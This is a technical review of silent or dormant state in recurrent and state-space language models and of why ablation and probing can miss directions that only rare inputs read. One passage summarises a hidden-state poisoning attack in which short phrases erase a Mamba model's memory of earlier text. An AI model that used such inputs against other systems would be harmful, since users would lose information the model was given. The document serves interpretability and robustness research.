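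The output projection is the same at every step, but its effect depends on the input because a gate comes before it. According to Dao and Gu, a Mamba block typically works at twice the model's width and then projects back down, so the projection discards at least half of the directions in the gated output. Suppose two channels enter the projection with weights 1 and −1, and a stored item adds 3 to both. These contributions cancel when both gates are 1, but with the same C and gates of 1 and 0.5, the item changes the projected output by 1.5.

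Normalisation divides the gated output by its overall size, so if the state in every head doubled and nothing else contributed to the output, the normalised result would stay the same. The size of the state therefore has almost no effect on the result while little new content enters, but it does have an effect once a new write changes the proportion of old content to new. Adding the residual does not generally cancel changes in the result, but a small change is harder to detect when the residual is large.

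An LSTM's output gate depends partly on earlier outputs, so content that leaks from one cell can open another cell's gate. Mamba-2 computes its decay, B, C and gate from the block's input, not from the block's own state. Unread content therefore cannot affect how the same layer treats the following tokens of a given text unless it first passes through the output y.

### Stored pairs and the queries that read them

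Unrolling the recurrence from an empty state gives the output as a sum over earlier tokens:

y_j = Σ (ā_j ··· ā_{i+1}) (C_j · B_i) x_i, summed over i from the first token to j

*Visual Mamba* (2024) factors the Mamba-2 map this way, into a decay and a dot product. *When control meets large language models* (2026) gives a more general form, in which the decay is a matrix between C and B and cannot be factored out.

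This is also the formula for linear attention. An attention layer compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and uses the results to weight the earlier tokens' values. Dao and Gu match C to the query, B to the key, x to the value, and the decay to a mask that gives older tokens less weight. Each token stores a value under a key, and the value reaches the output when a later query overlaps with that key.

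Ordinary attention passes its scores through a softmax, which gives every cached token a positive weight. Linear attention leaves out the softmax, and its dot products can be zero or negative. A stored pair in Mamba-2 can therefore be exactly silent at a given step.

Chance alone does not make a pair very silent. Two random directions in 128 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.09, so a random query would return a stored value at about 9% of the strength that a matching query would. Mamba-2 also applies SiLU to B and C by default, which keeps every entry above about −0.28. If the inputs to SiLU are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, this raises the average overlap to about 0.12. For a pair to be much quieter, training would have to separate its key from the queries of ordinary tokens.

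Capacity is another limit, because at most 128 keys can be mutually orthogonal in 128 dimensions, and a query that overlaps with several keys returns a mixture of their values. Two stored values can cancel in the readout for one query but not for another. The orthogonality condition on E therefore determines whether the stored content as a whole is silent, not whether an individual key-value pair is.

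In *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) use the same kind of expansion to draw attention maps for the original Mamba. Each map covers one channel and one sequence, and each entry is the weight of an earlier token's input in a later output. If a token's column contains only tiny values after its own position, later outputs in that sequence barely depended on what the token wrote to that channel. A different continuation would produce different queries, and so a different column.

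### Separate decay rates and corrective writes

The simple orthogonality result does not hold for the original Mamba (Mamba-1) because its coordinates decay at different rates. In the equations of Ali and colleagues, each step multiplies coordinate m of a channel by exp(Δ_t A[m]), where Δ_t is a positive step size computed from the input and A[m] is a learned negative number. The coordinates do not mix, but a combination of them changes direction as it decays.

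Suppose C is always (1, 1) and a stored change is (1, −1). If both coordinates shrink by a factor of 0.9 per step, as in a Mamba-2 head, the change stays silent indefinitely. If they shrink by factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the output differs by 0.4 after one step and by 0.56 after two. If N coordinates have N different rates, N steps with the same C are enough to expose a change in any coordinate that has a nonzero weight in C. When Mamba-1 repeats the same C, a coordinate can therefore stay silent if its weight is zero, but changes in coordinates with nonzero weights cannot keep cancelling each other. GHOST gives N as 16 for Mamba-1, so 16 steps are enough in principle, though the effect on the output is faint when the rates are close together.

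Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in Qwen3.5, changes what a write does. Its update and readout have the form

S_t = α_t S_{t−1} (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

o_t = S_t q_t

S is the state, k, v and q are the key, value and query, α_t is a decay, and β_t sets the write strength. For a key of length 1, the term in brackets removes a fraction β_t of what the state holds along k_t, and the last term stores the new value there. Only the decay affects directions orthogonal to k_t. *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) reports that the layer learns key–value associations better than Mamba-2 and clears its memory more adaptively than DeltaNet, the version without the decay.

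A write of this kind can also expose hidden state. Suppose the query is (1, 0) at every step and a value is stored along (0, 1), so the query does not read it. A token then arrives with β = 1 and a key halfway between the two axes. Removing the part of the old content along that key leaves the old value stored along (−0.5, 0.5), so the same query now returns it scaled by −0.5. The layer has to read the state along a key to correct what is stored there, and the correction may move old content into the direction that the next query reads.

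In Gated DeltaNet, a direction can therefore be orthogonal to every query over a stretch of steps and still not be silent. If it is also orthogonal to every key in that stretch, it is guaranteed to be silent, and the writes leave it unchanged.

### Upper layers and context

In the first layer of a language model, C_t depends on the current token and, through a short convolution, a few tokens before it. An upper layer computes C_t from the residual stream, which contains the outputs of all the layers below, so a direction in the hidden state may become visible only when a certain word appears in a certain kind of document.

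In a hypothetical two-layer model, the first layer stores whether the text began as a contract, and the second reads a particular direction only if that flag is set and the current token is a question mark. A vocabulary of 50,000 gives 2.5 billion ordered pairs of tokens, and an actual condition could involve far more than two tokens. The condition can also be vague, because an upper layer may compute its query from something like the topic or language of the text.

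In a deep network, a silent direction also does not imply that the information it stores is unused, because another layer may hold a copy. For example, a direction in layer 20 may be unread while layer 12 holds the same information and uses it at every step. In a hybrid model, the attention cache may also supply this information, but it cannot hold unread recurrent state, because it contains only what earlier layers output.

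### Decay, overwriting and flushing

Stored content can disappear without ever reaching the output. An LSTM forget gate with a pre-activation of 6 keeps 99.75% of its cell state at each step, which leaves about 8% of the original content after 1,000 steps. A GRU whose update gate has a pre-activation of −6 keeps the same fraction of its state.

In Mamba, the step size Δ_t controls both retention and writing. *Sparse Mamba* explains that a large Δ resets the state and gives the current input more weight, while a small Δ keeps the state and gives the input little weight. For a learned rate of A = −1, content has a half-life of 693 steps at Δ = 0.001 and 7 steps at Δ = 0.1. A single token with Δ = 5 leaves less than 1% of the earlier content.

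*GHOST* relies on this decay to justify its same-step measure, since later outputs contribute exponentially less. That is reasonable for a head that forgets within a few steps. But in a head that retains 99.9% per step, content can still be strong when a query matches its key hundreds of tokens later.

Mamba-2 cannot preserve one silent direction while clearing the rest of a head, because ā_t scales the whole table. Content that must last 1,000 tokens needs a head where those tokens cause little decay. At A = −1, this requires a small Δ, which also limits how much the tokens can write. A head with A = −0.01 avoids most of this conflict, because a write with Δ = 1 still leaves 99% of the earlier content. Gated DeltaNet can erase along one key and leave orthogonal content alone, which should make it better at keeping content dormant for a long time.

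Mamba-2 adds a new value to whatever is already stored under the same key, and a later query returns the sum. If the old contribution is 1 and the new one is −1, they cancel, and no query can recover either from that entry. Gated DeltaNet instead removes the old value as it writes the new one, and the removal is complete if β is 1. A GRU also completely replaces a unit's old value when the unit's update gate is fully open.

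A flush removes everything in a head at once by bringing the decay factor ā_t close to zero. Engineers sometimes do this deliberately when they join several texts into one long training sequence. Dao and Gu suggest setting ā_t to zero at the boundaries so that nothing passes from one text to the next.

An adversary may be able to cause a similar loss through the input alone. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, report that certain short phrases make Mamba models lose access to information from earlier in the text. They attribute this to the phrases irreversibly overwriting the state. They gave models abstracts of scientific papers, then such a phrase, then other abstracts, and finally true-or-false questions about the first group. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba scored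 0.24 without a phrase and averaged 0.09 over seven phrases.

Since 0.24 is already poor, the size of the drop is hard to interpret. A Transformer trained on the same data is a weak comparison because it scored only 0.03 without a phrase, but a stronger, instruction-tuned Transformer stayed at 0.98 or above throughout. Jamba, a 52-billion-parameter hybrid of Mamba and attention layers, also answered almost perfectly after the seven phrases, but some inputs optimised to disrupt it made its performance collapse. Its attention layers therefore seem to give only partial protection. Le Mercier and colleagues extend the finding to Mamba-2.

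Wrong answers alone cannot show whether the information was gone or still present but unread. Le Mercier and colleagues examined this more directly in the first layer of Mamba by comparing the state after a text and an optimised input with the state after that input alone. In the best case, the two states were nearly parallel (cosine 0.997). At that angle, the first state still has a component perpendicular to the second, about 8% of its length, so some of the text's content may have survived in a form that a suitable query could read. Further decay would shrink that component, and once it falls below the numerical precision of the stored state, no later input can recover it.

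## What trained networks store without showing it

A correct answer to a late question is more informative than a wrong one, because a purely recurrent network must have held the answer in its hidden state until then. Several kinds of experiment use this fact. Most measure whether the information reaches the output when needed, but few check whether the output revealed it earlier.

### Recalling stored pairs

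In an associative recall task, the model reads a list of key-value pairs and must return a key's value when that key reappears. Multi-query associative recall (MQAR) requires several values to be recalled in one sequence. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, give an example with the pairs A 6, B 3 and C 7, followed by B 2 5 0 9 C 4 A 8 1. The correct outputs are 3 at B, 7 at C and 6 at A, and the other symbols are filler. The pairs change with every sequence, so the weights can't contain the answers. The model also can't predict which key will reappear next, so it has to keep all three values.

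The network holds the value 6 for twelve steps until the second A triggers its retrieval. But MQAR scores only the outputs at query positions, so a network could output traces of the 6 at every step in between and still get a perfect score. Ordinary language-model training may discourage such traces, but MQAR does not. A high score is therefore good evidence that the network stores the value and reads it selectively, but not that the value stays out of the output until the query.

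Koren and colleagues removed the gates, decay and nonlinearities from a one-layer Mamba, leaving a short convolution followed by linear attention, and worked out how such a layer could solve the task. The convolution places each key next to the value that follows it, the layer adds the pair to its state, and a later query retrieves the value. If the layer has as many dimensions as there are symbols, a stored pair can have no effect at all on the output until its key reappears. If it has fewer, every stored pair slightly affects every readout.

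The weights of a trained linear model had almost exactly the predicted structure. Its hidden state looked random, but when Koren and colleagues multiplied it by the model's own input and output projections, it became a readable table of the stored pairs. The state therefore holds the pairs before any query arrives. In the compressed circuit with a state dimension of 16, even an unrelated query returns a pair at roughly a quarter of full strength.

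These leaks also limit how many pairs the layer can recall. Koren and colleagues derive the approximate probability of a correct answer as

p ≈ Φ( √(ND / (aF + N)) − √(2 ln V) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, N the state dimension, D the embedding dimension, F the number of pairs, V the number of symbols, and a about 5/4 for MQAR. With N = 16, D = 64 and 1,024 symbols, the formula gives 95% for 16 pairs and 32% for 64. Accuracies of trained models follow this curve closely. The derivation covers only the simplified layer, but pretrained Mamba-2 models with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters also recall less accurately as the number of pairs grows.

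A network might score well by guessing a plausible value instead of retrieving the right one. In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, a preprint on very small networks, Boesch and Wee (2026) controlled for this by reshuffling the values among the keys at test time and counting how often the network still gave the old value, which a network that retrieves should hardly ever do. They fixed the recurrent state at 1,024 numbers and changed one component at a time. With 32 key-value pairs, adding a convolution over four tokens raised accuracy from 0.52 to 0.98 for Gated DeltaNet and from 0.15 to 0.59 for Mamba-2. Better learning rates shrank the gain to about 0.13 for Gated DeltaNet but did not shrink it for Mamba-2.

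Boesch and Wee take this as support for earlier work that attributes Mamba's recall to its convolution rather than its recurrence. Other researchers dispute that attribution. Even if it is right, the convolution can't store all the pairs, because it covers only four tokens and a list of 32 pairs has 64. In the circuit that Koren and colleagues found, the convolution prepares each pair for storage, and the recurrent state then holds it.

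A second task in the same preprint comes closer to dormant storage. The network reads four pairs, then a long run of distractors, and has to answer one query at the end. Networks that could recall 32 pairs in the first task fell to chance on these four, even in sequences of only 64 tokens. The same architecture's score rose from 0.021 to 1.000 when the training sequences started with a short gap between pairs and query and gradually lengthened it. This curriculum succeeded on seven of ten random seeds, compared with one for training that only added more scored positions. Some of these networks read the sequence in both directions, so they could see the query before the distractors. The forward-only version, which has to carry the pairs through the distractors, succeeded on five of ten seeds.

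A small state can therefore carry unread information past many distractors, but it is hard to train a network to do this. Ordinary text contains gaps of every length, which might work like a curriculum, though this experiment doesn't test that.

For larger models, the nearest equivalent is the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a long, mostly irrelevant text contains one fact that the model must later report. Shen and colleagues enlarged the states of two pretrained recurrent models with 1.3 billion parameters by about half and trained them further. On texts of up to 64,000 tokens, average accuracy was 39.2% for Mamba-2 and 42.2% for gated linear attention, compared with 33.2% and 26.0% after further training without the enlargement. Limited state size therefore explains some of the failures. In the remaining failures, the model could have lost the fact or still held it in its state without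 reading it out.

One way to separate these two cases is to bypass the model's readout. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) trains separate networks to reconstruct the input text from Mamba's hidden states. The reconstructions lose substantially more information for mathematical tokens, organisation names and non-standard dialects of English than for other text. Unlike a recall test, this method can find content that the model never reads, but it can't show whether any later input would make the model use it.

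When a hybrid model answers correctly, the answer may have come from its attention cache. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) proves that one Mamba layer and two attention layers can together solve a form of associative recall with 99% probability on random inputs, but it does so with a hand-built construction, which doesn't describe what training finds. Recall scores are also becoming less useful for comparing hybrids. *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports that the basic task is now so easy that many similar designs solve it almost perfectly, so it uses a "phonebook" version, where keys and values span several tokens, to distinguish between hybrids.

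### Effective state-size

In *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size*, Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues (2025) measure how much of its memory a layer uses on a given sequence. They write the layer's action on that sequence as a matrix T that maps all the inputs to all the outputs, with the gates fixed at the values they took during the run. They cut the sequence at some position and keep the block of T that maps inputs before the cut to outputs after it. The rank of this block is the *effective state-size* (ESS). For example, if a thousand earlier tokens influence the later outputs only through their sum, the rank is 1, and a single stored number would have been enough.

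For a recurrent layer, the block is a product of two matrices. The first maps the earlier inputs to the state at the cut, and the second is the path-dependent observability matrix of the later steps. A state direction can therefore add to the ESS only if earlier inputs affect it and it affects later outputs, so the ESS doesn't count information stored in silent directions.

The key-token layer from earlier shows this. Suppose past tokens have written equally to both of its coordinates. If 50 ordinary tokens follow, the ESS is 1, because they read only the first coordinate. Replacing one of them with the key raises the ESS to 2. The state at the cut is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what the later tokens read.

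For a layer with fixed matrices, the rank is exactly the size of the smallest state that could do the same job. Parnichkun and colleagues acknowledge that when the matrices depend on the input, the smallest equivalent recurrence may depend on inputs that have not arrived yet, which no real recurrent network can use. They therefore treat the ESS as a lower bound on the state a layer needs and as a proxy for how much memory it uses. A real network has to store whatever any likely continuation might require, and part of the gap between that amount and the ESS is silent storage. The rest may be duplicated or useless content, which the ESS alone can't distinguish from silent storage.

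Computing a rank requires a rule for small singular values (the strengths of the independent paths through the block). One version counts only the singular values above a chosen tolerance. The other, which most of the experiments use, is the exponential of the entropy of the normalised singular values, so a weak path adds less than one to the rank. In the key-token layer followed by 49 ordinary tokens and the key, the singular values are 5.56 and 0.605, and this version gives 1.38 instead of 2. A direction that a single late token reads therefore counts for much less than one that every token reads, even if both hold the same amount of information.

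Despite this, the ESS predicts recall well. Parnichkun and colleagues trained small models with four kinds of layer on MQAR: softmax attention, plain linear attention, linear attention with a fixed decay, and gated linear attention, whose decay depends on the input. They varied the number of pairs, the sequence length and the state size. The ESS per stored pair correlated with accuracy much more strongly than the available state size per pair did. With 128 pairs, the two kinds of linear attention with decay often left much of a large state unused, because their ESS failed to grow during training. The correlation is consistent with a task in which queries retrieve what the model stored, but it provides little evidence about content that is never queried.

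In pretrained language models, including Falcon Mamba 7B, the ESS falls at tokens that mark the end of a segment of text. Less of the earlier text affects the outputs after such a token. The model may erase the old content, or it may keep the content but stop reading it.

In a comparison of four models with a billion parameters each, trained under identical conditions, the softmax attention model showed the strongest dip, followed by gated linear attention. Linear attention with a fixed decay showed a faint dip, and plain linear attention showed none. All three linear models compute their queries from the input, so if a change of queries were enough to cause the dip, plain linear attention should show it too. The dip seems to need a decay that the input controls, which suggests that gated recurrent layers mostly erase at delimiters. Softmax attention erases nothing from its cache, so its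 dip must come from later tokens giving the old ones little weight. The erasure in gated layers is inferred from the ordering of the models, and a direct test would have to look for the old content in the state after the delimiter.

### Grammatical number in an LSTM

In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb has to agree with "boy", not "cars". A language model that reads from left to right must remember the subject's number while it reads the words in between, where that number matters little. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied how an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained on Wikipedia, does this. For each sentence, they checked whether the network gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one, so guessing would score 50%.

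They then set each of the 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and repeated the test. Performance on the harder sentences consistently fell to around chance for only two of the units. Unit 988 matters when the subject is singular and unit 776 when it is plural.

| Type of sentence | Accuracy of the full network | Unit removed | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7% | 988 | 82% |
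| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | 988 | 54.2% |
| the boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3% | 776 | 79.2% |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 776 | 78.3% |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 776 | 48.0% |

Removing either unit lowered accuracy by less than ten percentage points on short sentences such as "the boy greets the guy". Other units also encode grammatical number in these sentences, in particular ten short-range units that track the number of the most recent noun. On sentences from a natural corpus, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing unit 988 made little difference, and its role became clear only on sentences designed to require it.

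The gates of the two units behave much as one would design them by hand. The input gate opens at the subject, and the cell stores the subject's number. Until the verb, the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0 (after a slight delay in closing), so the words in between barely change the stored value. The output gate opens when the network is about to predict the verb. In the example sentence, this happens at "cars", so reading that word brings the number of "boy" to the output.

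To test whether the two long-range units hold the subject's number throughout, which ablation alone would not show, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read the number from the network's activity at the subject, then applied it at every later word. The classifier remained accurate for these two units. For the rest of the network, it gave the opposite answer by the second noun, because those units had switched to the new noun's number.

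It is less certain that the stored number stays hidden until just before the verb. Lakretz and colleagues' account requires the output gate to be open at that point, but makes no precise prediction for earlier steps. They also conclude that the two units inhibit each other between subject and verb. In an LSTM, one unit can influence another only through its gated output, so if they are right, the gates don't close completely and some information about the number reaches the units' outputs during this time.

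Such a leak would be easy to miss. The two units have weights of opposite sign to singular and plural verb forms, so a partly open gate in the middle of a phrase would mostly shift the scores of verbs. The word that follows is probably not a verb, so the network's top prediction would stay the same. "Weakly expressed" is the safer description until someone measures the effect on the full set of output scores at each word.

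In the same network, stored information can also reach the output without deciding the answer. Lakretz and colleagues observed that when the network chose the wrong verb form, its long-range units nearly always favoured the right one. They suspect that the short-range units outweighed the long-range ones. In that case the output gate was open and the stored grammatical number reached the output, so it was not silent.

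A third unit, number 1150, seems to control how long the number units hold their content. It is active from the subject to the verb, and its connections push the number units' forget gates open and their input gates shut. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) describes such syntax units as signalling when to store number and when to release it. However, the connections that Lakretz and colleagues analysed lead to the input and forget gates, so their evidence explains how the network protects the number better than it explains what opens the output gate.

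### Evidence that a network takes in and ignores

Networks without gates can also be selective about what affects their output. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) trained two monkeys to watch moving coloured dots and report either the main direction of motion or the main colour, depending on a cue. The researchers recorded from the monkeys' prefrontal cortex and trained a recurrent network on the same task. They found no evidence that the brain filters out the irrelevant feature before it reaches this area. In the trained network, too, the irrelevant feature entered the state but had little effect on the choice.

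Their explanation combines an approximate line attractor with a selection vector. The line attractor is a line of states along which the network hardly drifts, so it can add up evidence there. The selection vector determines how far a push to the state eventually moves it along the line. The cue changes the selection vector, so the same push can move the state along the line in one context and fade away in the other.

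An invented linear example shows how observability can depend on context. The first coordinate holds its value and determines the choice. Colour evidence adds 1 to the second coordinate, which halves at every step. In the colour context, the amount it loses is added to the first coordinate, which eventually gains the full 1. In the motion context, that amount disappears, and the evidence doesn't affect the choice. If the context switched from motion to colour right after the evidence arrived, the evidence would still affect the choice, but if the switch came ten steps later, only about 0.001 of it would remain.

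The network thus does not use the irrelevant evidence and soon loses it. *Biologically plausible learning in recurrent neural networks reproduces neural dynamics* summarises the monkey results similarly, reporting that prefrontal neurons registered the irrelevant feature but that it had no long-term effect on their activity. The cue applied to the whole trial, so the task did not require the monkeys or the network to keep the other feature for later.

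How strongly the irrelevant feature appears depends on the method of analysis. Mante and colleagues used regression to find patterns of activity that correlate with motion, colour, context and choice. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, used another method to find such patterns and also found both relevant and irrelevant sensory information.

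Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, reach a different conclusion. They object that a pattern can correlate with a feature without contributing to the behaviour, and they show by perturbing a network that methods of this kind favour such patterns. Their own method fits a circuit of eight nodes to the activity and the choices together. In the circuit fitted to a trained network of 50 units, the context nodes inhibit the nodes for the irrelevant feature. Changing the corresponding connections in the full network altered its choices as the fitted circuit predicted. They found similar suppression in recordings from monkeys performing the task. If this is right, the state contains less unused evidence than the regressions suggested.

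The recordings may not settle the matter. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, found that two models fitted monkey data from this kind of task equally well. In one, context changes the recurrent dynamics, and in the other it slightly changes the inputs. For artificial networks, Langdon and Engel's intervention is stronger evidence than a good fit. But their network, which has separate excitatory and inhibitory units, is not the one that Mante and colleagues trained, and the two may have learned different solutions.

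A re-analysis of the 2013 network also casts doubt on the selection vector. In *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025) found that the network's 100-dimensional activity settles onto a one-dimensional curve with a stable state for each choice and an unstable point between them. The relevant evidence shifts the unstable point, and the network moves towards the stable state on its side of that point. For some weak inputs, the evidence directly pushes the network along the curve towards the wrong choice, but the network still reaches the correct one. A linear test of which directions affect the output could therefore mislead if it treats the evidence only as a push and ignores how it changes the dynamics.

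Inputs can also expose structure in a network's weights, as distinct from its stored state. In *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017) built networks from random connections plus a simple pattern defined by two vectors. If the two vectors are orthogonal, the network's spontaneous activity shows no sign of the pattern, but an input that overlaps with one vector produces activity along the other. Because the pattern is in the weights, this can happen even if the network has no earlier input to remember.

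The best candidate for dormant state in these decision tasks is the context, not the irrelevant evidence. In Langdon and Engel's version, the cue appears briefly and the dots follow after a short delay. During the delay, the network has to store which feature will be relevant, before any evidence arrives. The dots then reveal this memory, because it determines how the network responds to them. The task requires this delayed effect, but it doesn't require the two outputs to be the same in both contexts during the delay. Comparing the outputs across contexts during that period would show whether the stored context is silent or only weakly expressed.

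## Why ablation on ordinary inputs misses silent directions

In a recurrence with fixed matrices, ablation on one test sequence shows whether a state direction can affect the output. In a selective model, ablating a direction can leave the output exactly unchanged on every text in a large test set, even though that direction determines the output on some other text.

This follows from the earlier formula for a change to the state H_t of a Mamba-2 head. Let v be a direction of length 1 among the columns of H_t, and let m = H_t v be what the state holds along v, with one number for each row. Removing this content at step t changes the readout k steps later by

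−(ā_{t+k} ··· ā_{t+1}) · m · (v · C(u_{t+k}))

If v is orthogonal to C at every step of the test text, the change is zero no matter how large m is. The layers above then receive the same input as they would without the ablation, so the whole model's output is exactly the same. This holds whether the experimenter removes the content once or at every step, because the change contains the factor v · C in both cases.

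Replacing m with another value r changes −m in the formula to r − m but leaves the other factor the same. Zero, mean and resample ablation differ only in their choice of r. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) adds a version that uses whichever constant does the least damage on average. On texts where the network never reads v, no constant does any damage.

For example, suppose the key-token layer from earlier has 1 stored in its second coordinate. Suppose also that this coordinate averages 0.2 over other texts and is −1 for the text chosen for resampling.

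| Replacement value | Change in the output over 50 ordinary tokens | Change at step 50 if that token is the key |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.605 |
| 0.2 (mean) | 0 | −0.484 |
| −1 (resampled) | 0 | −1.210 |

Gradient estimates replace the intervention with a slope, the change in loss per unit of stored content. For the Mamba-2 head, this slope is a sum over later steps, and each term again contains v · C. Li and Janson object to gradients because they describe only small changes, which can mislead in a very nonlinear model. Here the problem is instead that the gradient is measured on a text that never reads v. The output on that text does not depend on the stored amount, so a slope of zero is accurate for changes of any size, but the slope may not be zero on a text that does read v.

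For Mamba-1 and Gated DeltaNet, a product of matrices replaces the decay factors, and the general condition for a null result, W(u)δ = 0, applies. An LSTM's output gate never closes completely, so its result is very small instead of zero.

Much of the work on better ablation methods addresses the opposite worry, that ablation exaggerates a component's importance, for instance because zero is an arbitrary value to a model (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026). Li and Janson distinguish deletion, the loss of information about the input, from spoofing, the confusion that a misleading or inconsistent replacement causes. They compared methods on indirect object identification (IOI), in which GPT-2 Small has to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the name that occurs only once. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% of the damage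 of zero ablation, 33% of that of mean ablation and 18% of that of resample ablation, so most of the damage the older methods measured on this task was spoofing. Optimal ablation gives a cleaner estimate when the test inputs use the component, but it always gives the lowest figure, so it can't reveal an effect that another method wrongly measured as zero.

### What a null result can mean

The formula suggests three explanations for a null result. The state's component along v may have been the same as its replacement. It may have differed, but no token in the text made the difference affect the output. Or a token may have done so only after the experimenter stopped measuring.

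Suppose a network reads a name at token 20 and a question about that name at token 900. An experimenter who removes the name from the hidden state at token 30 and scores the next 100 tokens will find no effect, but would find one by scoring the next 900. If the text contains no question about the name, scoring more of it will not reveal an effect.

| Explanation | Does the state vary along v between texts? | Does measuring for longer on the same text reveal an effect? |
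|---|---|---|
| Nothing stored | No | No |
| Stored, but this text never reads it | Yes | No |
| Stored, and read after the measurement ended | Yes | Yes, unless it has decayed |

The exception for decay matters in practice, because a very late read may find almost nothing left.

If all the test texts store the same amount along v, mean and resample ablation replace that amount with itself and find no effect, even if the network uses it constantly. Zero ablation would reveal such a constant. The direction v may also be empty in the test texts only because nothing in them writes to it. If one text in 1,000 contains something that writes to v and, independently, one in 1,000 contains something that reads it, only one text in a million contains both, and the write has to come before the read.

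The LSTM unit that records when a subject is singular is a mild real example. Removing it had almost no effect on a natural corpus, but that was mostly due to the choice of corpus, since purpose-built sentences revealed the unit's role.

### Large effects on rare inputs

Suppose that removing a direction raises the loss by 10 nats on one input in a million and does nothing on the rest. A nat is the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms, and 10 nats means that the probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 22,000. That is enough to change the answer completely. But the average over all inputs rises by only

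10 × 0.000001 = 0.00001 nats.

A direction that costs 0.00001 nats on every input has exactly the same average, although its removal would change almost nothing anywhere.

Most test sets would miss the average effect of 0.00001 nats because they would contain no input of the rare kind. An experimenter needs about 3 million randomly chosen inputs for a 95% chance of including at least one. When the direction is nearly silent rather than exactly silent, noise makes the effect harder to detect. If the effects on ordinary inputs scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01 nats, the average over a million inputs has a standard error of 0.00001 nats, which is as large as the effect.

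Recording the largest effect of ablation as well as the average would make a 10-nat change obvious, provided the sample contains the input that produces it. Averaging importance scores over calibration data hides the change in the same way that averaging ablation effects does. Using a larger random sample to find the input takes more compute than searching for it directly.

### Backups

Ablation can also give a null result for a component that the network is using on the test text, because another component compensates. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family. They gave it prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The first calculates how much the layer's output directly adds to the score of the model's preferred answer.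 The second replaces that output with its value on other prompts, lets the rest of the model respond, and measures how far the score falls.

For most prompts and layers, the ablation measure was smaller, although one would expect it to be at least as large because removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output. In one example, after McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more than it had in the intact model and made up for part of the loss. Dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, would be an obvious explanation for this compensation, but the model was trained without it.

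*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find such backups. In the IOI task, three attention heads in GPT-2 Small normally copy the right name to the output, and earlier work had identified eight backup heads. The model's preference for the right name is measured as the difference between the two names' scores. Removing the three main heads changes it by only 0.28, from a starting value of 2.57. But removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

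Gong and colleagues prove that no score computed for one component at a time on the intact model can reliably find dormant backup components. They construct a model in which a dormant backup and an irrelevant component have the same activity, the same gradient and an ablation effect of zero, so any score based on these quantities ranks them equally. After the main component is removed, ablating the backup changes the output, but ablating the irrelevant component still has no effect.

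Gong and colleagues therefore measure each candidate's ablation effect twice, with the main components present and with them removed, and rank candidates by the increase. On the IOI task, their method separated the eight known backups from the other heads with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665, and ordinary single ablation scored 0.603. To check whether any similar damage would work as well, they instead removed each of 16 other sets of three heads whose removal hurt the model about as much, and the score fell to about 0.40. The method requires knowing which components are the main ones. The experiments were on Transformers, so no one has tested whether recurrent layers have backups that the method could find.

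A silent direction and a dormant backup look the same in a single ablation. Damaging the model reveals the backup on the same text, whereas the silent direction appears in the intact model when the text changes. Removing more of the same Mamba-2 state does not reveal a silent direction, because C does not depend on that state and v · C stays at zero. Removing parts of lower layers might reveal it, because this changes the input used to compute C, but the damaged model's queries may never occur in normal use.

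A state can also hold the same information along several directions. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) tested a common procedure in which researchers train a linear classifier, or probe, to read a quantity from a model's activity, delete the direction the probe uses, and see whether the model still does the task. A new probe trained after the deletion recovered the original accuracy in every case, even when Jiang had deleted all the directions the first probe used. The deletion had not removed the information, so its effect on the task could not show whether the model needed the information.

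Jiang then deleted directions repeatedly, fitting a new probe each time, and compared the damage with that from deleting random subspaces of the same size. Representations that had looked irrelevant turned out to account for most of the task performance. For a recurrent state, this adds another possible explanation to the table above. The network may use the information when it processes later tokens, but get it from a copy that the experimenter left in place. A refitted probe can detect a linearly encoded copy, but it can't show whether the network uses it.

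### Ablation and patching measure different quantities

Activation patching runs a model on one input while copying in part of its internal activity from a run on another input. It uses the same operation as resample ablation, but the experimenter chooses the two inputs so that the copied part should change the answer in a predictable way. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, shows that a component can flip the answer when patched without damaging it when removed, and vice versa.

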